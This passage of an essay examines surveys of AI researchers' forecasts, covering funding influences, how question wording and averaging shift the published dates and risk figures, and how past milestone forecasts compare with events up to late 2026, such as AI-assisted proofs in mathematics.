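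Company researchers' other answers fit less well with the idea that they want to promote their employer's technology. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, 7% named hype, compared with 4% of researchers at universities and research organisations. People trying to promote a technology would be unlikely to complain that others exaggerate it. Company researchers were also slightly more likely to name job losses (9% compared with 7%).

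The question on training data is a better test, because AI companies would have to pay or negotiate if they needed permission for every text and image. Even so, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics thought that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 2% of university researchers and practically no company researchers named environmental harm as their greatest worry, a gap in the direction that suits companies.

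O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the open answers into 51 categories and looked for differences between several kinds of respondent, so a few differences would appear by chance. The results on hype and the environment are probably too strong to be due to chance. But choice of employer or inside knowledge could also explain them, and the survey cannot separate either from the effect of a salary.

Evidence from other sciences is only a loose guide to bias in surveys of AI researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and says it is commonly accepted that private funding biases research. This makes it reasonable to suspect a similar bias in AI, but we can't use it to estimate the size of any bias in the ESPAI's results, because the circumstances differ. Tobacco companies paid for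 research on their own products and all wanted the same conclusion. An ESPAI respondent spends 15 minutes on a questionnaire that no employer has commissioned, and it is unclear which answer the employer would prefer.

### Who pays for the ESPAI

Survey organisers also have an interest in the results. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Some researchers suspect that these ties influenced the extinction questions. A survey that found no concern about extinction would presumably have been less welcome to funders trying to prevent it and received less press coverage.

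Grace considers the charge unlikely. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to act dishonourably to get it. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then put bias back in out of obligation to the funders. She concedes that the payments are more visible than any subtle bias would be, so a group that only wanted to look fair might make them too. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

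This is a good defence against the accusation of cheating. The organisers have also kept nearly the same questions since 2016, so they cannot adjust the wording after an inconvenient result. They publish findings that an alarmist would leave out, such as most respondents' optimism.

Funders can influence a survey without anyone cheating, by choosing whom to fund. If money for asking about extinction is easy to get, people who find extinction important will run more surveys, and their surveys will ask about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that the focus was on "How much should we worry?" rather than on a careful analysis of risks. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted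 it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

O'Donovan and colleagues raise the same issue by describing the ESPAI as the work of an organisation focused on existential risk. Their own centre studies responsible innovation and public participation, and they conclude that policymakers should spend less time speculating about future risks and more on present ones that concern the public. Their open question about worries suits that conclusion as much as the extinction question suits AI Impacts. To their credit, they report that they expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's but found surprising agreement about risks.

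## How wording and averaging change the number

Even with a perfectly representative sample and honest answers, a survey's published figure could still depend on how the organisers phrased the question and combined the replies. The ESPAI shows how large this effect can be, because AI Impacts gave random groups of respondents different versions of its main questions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

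Each ESPAI question about the date of a milestone has two forms. Half the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of reaching the milestone to get that high. The other half get three time limits and estimate the chance that AI will reach the milestone within each. The limits are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, but the longest limit is 50 years for every other milestone. This discrepancy entered an earlier round by mistake, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

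A consistent person would give matching answers to both forms. Yet Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the respondents who got probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who got time limits put it 34 years away. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data, gives the median answers before any processing:

| What respondents had to fill in | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
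| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

So the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 50% or 30%, depending on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Answers about single occupations show the same pattern. Among respondents who were given time limits and asked for probabilities, the median researcher saw a 50% chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

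Nobody has shown why time limits lead to later dates. One possible reason is that a researcher who is asked for the year when the probability reaches 90% has to picture the milestone arriving, while one who is asked for the probability "within 10 years" can just write 0%. Neither form is obviously better, so AI Impacts combines them to get the published date of 2047. That date would have been about 2040 if everyone had received probabilities, and about 2057 if everyone had received time limits.

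The effect of wording went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. It has little effect on comparisons between rounds, because AI Impacts uses both forms every time. Wording did not cause the shift towards earlier dates in 2023, since even the respondents with time limits gave 34 years, less than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL, which covers every occupation, should arrive no later than HLMI, which covers every task.

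Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they offer a few possibilities. One is that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions make them. This seems plausible, because "task" suggests something short and well specified, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, difficult colleagues and problems that nobody has specified.

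The gap may also arise because only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. If a disruption would stop automation for good, the chance of FAOL by any year would be the chance of HLMI by that year multiplied by the chance of avoiding the disruption. The HLMI forecast reaches 80% in 2110, so for this instruction to explain why FAOL reaches 50% only in 2116, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disruption at nearly 40%. Few of them are likely to think it that probable, so the instruction probably explains only part of the gap.

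The preceding questions may also matter. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, with 91 write-in answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. Someone who has just decided that machines will need 80 years to replace a mathematician can hardly answer "30 years" for all occupations. Respondents who got the HLMI question had no such example in front of them.

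The ESPAI contains a rougher third estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. When Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, the median time for an area to reach human level was 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But it only weakly supports the earlier date, because one area of AI can reach human level while machines still do many jobs very badly.

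Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, half of the respondents who answered a question about AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' views on how much society should prioritise safety research were practically the same, even though the extra example might have made it more attractive to people who dislike talk of extinction.

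### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

The three extinction questions differ by only a few words. In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances", and in the control version it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

In 2023, the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more fell, as expected, from 47% to 41% when the question covered only the next century. The mean fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%, so respondents apparently placed almost nine-tenths of the risk within that period.

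Answers were higher when the question specified a loss of control, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the general one that includes it. The rise in the same share from 47% to 51% could be chance, but the rise in the mean from 16.2% to 19.4% probably isn't. It is about three standard errors if both sets of answers were as spread out as Kauk found for the general version. In 2022, the median was also higher for the control version, at 10% compared with 5% for the general version. Psychologists have long known that people often judge an event more likely when the question describes how it could happen, and that looks like the explanation here.

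The question about HLMI's long-run impact has a different problem. Its worst category is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and respondents have to decide for themselves what else belongs there. Most people would include a permanent world dictatorship, and some might include mass unemployment. Because the category is broad and the question assumes that HLMI will exist, the answers should be higher than those to the questions about extinction or disempowerment. But the medians were similar (5% for this question, and 5% or 10% for the others), which Grace and colleagues take as a hint that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment.

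The means are less consistent. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, while the means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so largely the same people gave the broader category, an extremely bad outcome, a much lower probability on average.

The question format could explain the difference. On the long-run question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they can only raise the probability of the worst one by lowering others. An extinction question has a single box, where a worried respondent can write 50% without adjusting any other answer.

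The word "disempowerment" could also be responsible. If AI systems ran everything and people lived long, comfortable lives with no say in how the world works, that might count as permanent and severe disempowerment. Some researchers would call that future extremely bad, and others might call it good on balance. AI Impacts chose the phrase to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. It acknowledges that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

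### Percentages or odds

All of these questions ask for a percentage. A test on college graduates suggests that this format could affect the answers more than any of the wording does. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the test in 2023 with the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and experienced forecasters had estimated the same risks.

In one version of the test, the graduates gave their estimate as a percentage. In the other, they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) gives the medians for human extinction by 2100 as 5% and 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. Grace and colleagues describe a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for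 existential risks from AI. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the test cannot separate their effects.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for doubting that ESPAI respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. One is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see why they would write 5.

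But the graduates' median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, the same as the researchers'. In the other format, it was 1 in 15 million. The graduates may have had no settled number in mind and adapted to whichever scale they were shown. If so, their 5% was not a firm belief, though Grace is right that it was not a clumsy way of writing 0.0001% either.

Grace also argues that many researchers gave larger answers, such as 10% or 50%, and that it would be strange if they had all been trying to express a minuscule risk. This is convincing for the people who wrote 50%, but the median could fall sharply even if their answers hold. If the 47% who gave at least 10% on the general question would give the same answers in any format, and the other 53% would switch to one in a million, the median would drop from 5% to one in a million. The mean would stay above 13%, and 47% of researchers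 would still give at least 10%. The format problem therefore threatens the median much more than the finding that a large minority sees a serious risk.

She also argues that she knew of only one observation of the effect when she wrote the FAQ in October 2025, and that even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily better. She is right that they may not be, because an example about lightning can lower estimates just as a scale from 0 to 100 can raise them. The graduates' answer makes human extinction 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the example, which is hard to defend as a considered judgement about a century in which nuclear weapons exist.

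Grace expects that if the effect were widespread and lasting, people would lower their estimates sharply after thinking more about the subject and coming across other small probabilities. The ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject did not give lower numbers. But worry may have led many of them to the subject, and years of reading about AI risk are different from seeing a list of rare events just before answering.

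An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, gave a similar opinion in a personal capacity in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not spent much time on this kind of framing. The employee thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the topic, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.

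The odds format seems likely to lower AI researchers' answers by much less than a factor of nearly a million, but even a factor of ten would turn a median of 5% into 0.5%. The size of this error in the published percentages will remain unknown until someone tests both formats on randomly assigned groups of AI researchers.

### From three answers to one date

Turning thousands of replies into "2047" takes several more steps, each involving choices. Grace and colleagues first removed about 1,350 (nearly 8%) of the 17,793 sets of three answers given by the 2023 respondents. Most of these were incomplete or had probabilities that fell over time, although AI cannot be more likely to reach a milestone within 10 years than within 20. They removed another 117 sets in which the probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had probably misread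 the form and divided 100% among three periods.

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". The analysts entered these answers as 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had used the latest year anyone else gave. Such large values would distort a simple average of years. When Adamczewski averaged the years respondents gave for a 90% chance of HLMI, he got 457,000. Four entries of 100,000,000 among 875 people are enough to produce that figure.

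Grace and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging probabilities. Someone who thinks HLMI will never arrive contributes a probability of about zero to every year in the forecast, whether the computer stores "never" as a million years or a hundred million.

To average probabilities for every year, the analysts need a full curve for each person, and they have only three points. They therefore fit a gamma distribution, a type of curve that statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine its exact shape, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually misses the third. The software chooses the curve that makes

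(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible, where p is the probability a respondent gave for time t and F(t) is the height of the curve at that time.

Fitting a curve to people's answers sometimes distorts what they said. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Those points are close together on a graph, but the fit reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski estimates that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

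The analysts then take the mean of everyone's curves at each year, whereas Adamczewski takes the median. An invented example with three researchers shows the difference:

| Chance of HLMI by | Anna | Boris | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 3% | 0% | 21% | 3% |
| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 1% | 37% | 20% |
| 2050 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 2070 | 100% | 80% | 6% | 62% | 80% |
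| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 45% | 80% | 95% |

Both methods give an even chance by 2050. But the mean reaches 20% around 2030 and 80% in 2100, while the median reaches 20% in 2040 and 80% in 2070. Anna's forecast raises the mean in the early years, and Carla's lowers it in the later years. The median matches Boris's forecast regardless of how far Anna's and Carla's are from his, so it makes the group look more certain than it is.

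Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds because it gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski compares the pair 1% and 10% with the pair 0.1% and 10%. Their ordinary means are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. He could not use this method on the ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the average zero.

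### Which choices move the date

Adamczewski's preferred analysis differs from the published one in how it fits and averages the curves. It also treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. The results are as follows:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
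| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method for FAOL gives 2110 for an even chance, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The choice of curve hardly affects the combined forecast. Adamczewski found little change when he replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points. He developed these curves and keeps their mathematics proprietary, so he might have had a reason to overstate their effect, but to his credit he calls it minimal. He also tried a better rule for choosing the gamma curves, which made almost no difference. The bad fits seem either to cancel out or to be too few to matter.

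Using the median instead of the mean changes the early and late dates a lot but barely changes the date for a 50% chance, as in the example with Anna, Boris and Carla. The switch also explains why the pooled forecast in the table reaches 80% earlier than either of the forecasts above it. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether an analyst takes the median of the years or of the probabilities.

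Pooling moves the main date from 2047 to 2073. In 2047 the HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is still below 20%, so even with an ordinary mean, the pooled forecast would be below 35% that year and would reach 50% later.

Whether to pool the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) depends on whether the two are the same event. If they are, there is little reason to report them separately, and Adamczewski points out that AI Impacts already pools answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. If respondents understood them as different events, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't correspond to either one. Giving both dates seems safer, since the disagreement between them is itself one of the survey's main findings. Adamczewski argues, however, that readers will remember one number anyway, and that separate results let them choose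 the one they like.

Adamczewski prefers to give a range, summarising that researchers consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. He also shows how much individuals differ, with the middle half of researchers giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. The narrow band around the average curve in the original chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average, though a hasty reader could mistake it for this range of opinion. The band gets narrower as more people reply, however much they disagree. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed his work and invited others to try their own variations with his open-source code.

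### Headlines about half of researchers

People who learn about the survey from articles that cite it seem to see mostly the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and the other also gave the FAOL date, 2116. Seven articles are a tiny sample.

The risk figures are just as easy to distort. The abstract by Grace and colleagues says that "between 38% and 51%" of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A writer can turn this into "half of AI researchers say there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" without inventing anything. The writer reports only the highest of four results, which comes from the control version, and cuts "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"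 to fit a headline. The writer also shortens "researchers who replied" to "researchers".

The sentence may then shrink further, to "AI researchers put the risk at 10%". That was the median for the control version only.

Even the original article is inconsistent here. Its abstract describes 41% to 51% of respondents as giving "at least" 10%, while a passage in the main text describes them as giving "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right for the control version, because its median was exactly 10%. If 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been higher. The slip matters because people like round numbers, and many answer exactly 10%.

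Critics can make the opposite mistake by dividing the roughly 337 people who gave at least 10% on the control version by all 2,778 respondents. That gives only 12%, but most of those respondents never saw that question.

Even an accurate writer can choose the impression to give, by quoting either the general version's median of 5% or its mean of 16%.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Survey organisers can make this kind of mistake about their own results. In November 2025, the LEAP report by Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

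But the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It did not ask for the chance that any scenario would happen. Settling a forecast by what a panel says later is called intersubjective resolution. The scenarios are too broad for anyone to observe directly which one happened, and a vote gives the organisers something to score, so they can reward accurate forecasts.

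A share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard compares the difference to an election forecast, in which a model that expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" would answer 30%, and so would one who is 99% sure.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let p be the probability that progress really is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it even if it were not. The share that a forecaster should expect is:

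expected share = p·a + (1 − p)·b

This equals p only in special cases, such as when the forecaster trusts the whole panel to judge correctly, so that a is 100% and b is 0%. If a is 80% and b is 10%, a forecaster who answers 23% thinks rapid progress has a 19% chance. If b is 20% instead, the same answer corresponds to a 5% chance. Experts often disagree about what AI can do today, so it would be optimistic to assume that they will agree in 2030.

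Bouchard also criticized the announcement for leaving out that panelists were choosing the best match. A vote for "slow" could therefore come from someone who expected far less progress than that scenario describes. The slow scenario was also quite ambitious, with household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard argued that making this the lowest option would encourage respondents to see a lot of progress as normal.

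Connacher Murphy, replying for himself and not for the Institute, agreed that the text should mention the best match. He defended the scenarios by saying that people disagree widely about what AI can already do, and noted that some respondents thought it had already reached the slow scenario. He also defended presenting the shares as probabilities, because the forecast was to be settled by the vote, but accepted that the report had not made this clear. He added that other questions in the survey cover a wider range of outcomes. Bouchard's worry about the lowest option is reasonable, but only a test that gave a less ambitious option to a random group of respondents could show whether it changed the answers.

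The Institute had corrected the wording by 2 December 2025, after a forum user called titotal had also pressed the point. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. That describes the question accurately but doesn't give the experts' own probability of rapid progress. Some panelists may also have misread the question and given their own probability, in which case the 23% mixes answers to two questions.

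## How well past surveys of AI researchers predicted events

Nobody can check an extinction estimate against events yet, but the ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do specific tasks, and some of the forecast dates have passed. The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Comparing these forecasts with events is the most direct test of researchers' foresight, although it doesn't test how well they predict the technology's effects on humanity.

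### Deciding whether AI has met a milestone

Respondents estimate when each task will be "feasible". Grace and colleagues define this as when one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to, and respondents should ignore whether any lab would. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but a task may also be feasible without one. For example, one task is to beat the best human players on new levels of the video game Angry Birds. A large AI company might manage that in a few months, but it has little reason to try.

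Some milestones are also loosely worded. An AI system must handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", and a song must be good enough to reach the US Top 40. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song topped a Billboard chart of digital sales, where a few thousand purchases can be enough. The Top 40 is much harder to reach, but a song could be good enough for it and still miss it because nobody has heard of the singer.

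Even forecasters who write their own questions can leave them ambiguous. When Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reviewed forecasts he had made in early 2017, he expected trouble with vague words such as "impressive" progress. He also found gaps he had not expected, such as missing details about how to measure performance on Atari games. Afterward, he trusted his own short-term forecasts a little less.

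One outcome cannot refute a forecast that gives a 50% chance by a certain date. If researchers give AI an even chance of achieving a task by 2030 and it does so in 2026 or 2040, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A fair test is to add up the probabilities that researchers gave for many tasks by a particular date, and compare the total with the number of those tasks that AI had achieved by then.

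### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the forecasts for 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work, he looked at which tasks researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He counted only achievements that labs had made public, so his count is probably somewhat low.

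Together, the forecasts implied that AI would achieve about nine tasks, and Levermore judged that it had achieved ten. He admits that these judgements were partly subjective and gives a 90% range of 7 to 15.

The close match is less impressive than it looks. Even if the tasks were independent, the probabilities he used would imply a standard deviation of about 2.2, so any count from 5 to 13 would have been unsurprising. But the tasks are correlated, because better language models help with essays, translation and factual questions all at once, so the count could easily have been much higher or lower.

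Levermore also gave the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.19, or 0.21 in a second version of the post. Both are better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A forecaster who knew that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, would have scored 0.215 by answering 31% every time. The researchers did slightly better than that or about the same, depending on the version, even though they did not know the total in advance.

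The researchers seemed to know which tasks AI would be able to do first. When Levermore randomly swapped their forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. Levermore tried only one random arrangement, but the difference is large.

He also tested whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. Multiplying or dividing the time to every predicted date by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Even multiplying it by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, which suggests the researchers had the pace about right.

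Part of this effect probably comes from Levermore's method, though. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted the forecast as 10% instead of estimating a figure in between. Many answers were exactly five years, just inside his limit of five and a half. Stretching five years to six moves these answers past the limit, so a forecast he had counted as 50% can drop to 10%, and the score changes a lot even though the forecast has hardly changed.

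Better scoring is now possible because half of the 2016 respondents gave the chance that AI would manage a task within 10 years, and that period ended in 2026. Asking instead for the date at which the chance is even can lead to quite different scores. For the Top 40 song, the median such date was 10 years away, but respondents who gave a probability for 10 years put it at only 27.5%. The first answer scores 0.25 whether or not such a song turns out to have been feasible in time. The second scores 0.53 if it was and 0.08 if it was not.

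*Forecasting AI Progress* reports another set of forecasts, made by 296 researchers in 2019, but nobody seems to have published a score for its milestone forecasts. Many of the same people or their close colleagues answered both surveys, so scoring these forecasts would show whether three more years of experience had improved the field's forecasting.

### A bestseller before a theorem

The clearest failed prediction so far concerns mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel in about 2030, but not to produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem until 20 years later, around 2050.

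The second date was odd from the start because, on the chart of the 2023 forecasts, the open problem seems to come slightly after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which had an even chance of arriving by 2047. HLMI covers every task that people do, including mathematics, so no single task can come after it. The combined forecast was therefore inconsistent, although each respondent may have been consistent, since different random groups answered about different tasks.

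AI then reached a milestone in mathematics decades earlier than predicted. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check every logical step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs, and it passed.

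This was certainly a long-standing open problem, but the milestone also requires the AI, given a list of such problems, to "solve one without more input from humans". Alpöge gave a good deal of input. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that he had Claude combine two different ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right comparison, after which it "far outpaced" him.

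Headlines differed on who deserved the credit. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) put the mathematician first, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited the AI, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) credited both. The Association for Human Mathematics criticized the announcement in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), calling the Lean program "AI-generated" and complaining that no human could claim to understand it.

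The Riemann proof does not meet the milestone as the survey worded it. It also doesn't show that the milestone was infeasible, because "feasible" covers what a lab could have done, and Claude might have found a proof without Alpöge. The question Murphy and colleagues asked in 2025 is easier to judge. Their median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Claude's help was clearly substantial.

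The next case came twelve days later, on 2 December, when Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place, apart from trivial cases. The answer is no, and the proof constructs an operator that leaves no such part in place.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release credits an internal Claude model with the result. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof separately, ran it through three checking programs, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

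This result fits the milestone much better. Checking a finished proof and tidying its presentation do not count as helping to solve the problem. People presumably chose the problem and gave it to the model, but the milestone allows them to supply a list of problems. A strict judge could ask to see all the instructions the model received. Unless those contain mathematical hints, AI met this milestone about 24 years before the date by which the surveyed researchers gave it a 50% chance.

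A third case is less clear. In September 2026 OpenAI solved another Millennium Prize Problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Harrison Dupré writes that an AI model "helped" the company solve it and that a dispute over credit followed. If the model needed little help, the milestone was reached in September instead of December, a small difference given that the forecast was 2050.

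The novel is harder to judge. No AI-written book has clearly passed the test, but publishers and readers may avoid such books for reasons unrelated to quality, so AI could already be capable of writing a bestseller. Even if it had been capable on the day of the 2023 survey, the gap between the novel and the open problem would be about three years, not 20.

### Why researchers misjudged mathematics

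Respondents probably gave too much weight to the previous year's events. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Among respondents who estimated dates for fixed probabilities, the date by which AI would have an even chance of writing a bestselling novel was about six years earlier in the 2023 round than in the 2022 round, while the date for proving publishable theorems didn't change.

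AI is easier to train in mathematics than in fiction because a computer can check a formal proof. A lab can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and train it on the attempts that work, but there is no comparable test for a good novel. Researchers could have thought of this in 2023, and some surely did, but the combined forecast hardly reflects it. Grace and colleagues cite an April 2024 report in which AI still trailed people in competition mathematics, and note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months later.

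AI researchers were not unusually bad at predicting this. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz shows that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was still about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Tao and the Metaculus forecasters had three more years of evidence than the survey's respondents, though they were forecasting a harder task, solving one particular problem rather than any one problem on a list.

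The survey forecast was also less certain than "2050" suggests. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If their combined curve for the open problem had a similar shape, they also gave a solution about a 10% chance by now, which gives a poor Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. But an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so we should expect a few surprises of this size among the survey's 39 tasks.

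### Other milestones

The table adds other milestones from the 2016 and 2023 rounds. The 2016 dates come from the first ESPAI paper, except the date for the song, which is the median that Levermore reports. Grace and colleagues show most of the 2023 task dates only as points on a chart, so those dates are approximate. The 2022 dates were on average one year later than the 2023 dates.

Two kinds of evidence in the table come from outside the surveys. The first is a contest for AI systems that repair software without human help, whose final DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in August 2025. The systems found previously unknown flaws in real open-source projects and supplied patches for some of them. The second is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only general direction, which was about a quarter by August 2026. Such systems could very likely build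 a payment website or adjust an existing language model.

| Milestone | Even chance expected by | Position in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new Angry Birds levels | 2019 (2016 round) | Late | Levermore: games behind forecasts in early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | About 2022 (2016 round) | Late | Levermore: robotics behind forecasts in early 2023 |
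| Write simple, readable Python code | About 2024 (2016 round) | Met early | Levermore: coding ahead of forecasts |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 (2016 round) | Met early | Levermore: text generation ahead of forecasts |
| Write a Top 40 song | 2026 (2016 round) | Unclear | Success on a sales chart only |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 (2016 round), after 2033 (2023 round) | Not yet due | Grace and colleagues: forecast moved later |
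| Build a payment website from scratch, or fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier (2023 round) | Almost certainly met early | AI's share of work at Anthropic |
| Find and patch a flaw in popular open-source software | 2033 or earlier (2023 round) | Met early | DARPA's contest |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 (2016 round), about 2030 (2023 round) | Unclear | No clear test |
| Routinely produce publishable theorems | About 2060 (2016 round), mid-2040s (2023 round) | Probably met early | Williams: 706 results from OpenAI in October 2026 |
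| Solve a long-standing open problem alone | About 2050 (2023 round) | Almost certainly met early | Go Check Yourself |

The claim about publishable theorems needs a "probably" because the AI must also think up the theorems and work autonomously. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, but we can't tell from that number alone how much people contributed to each.

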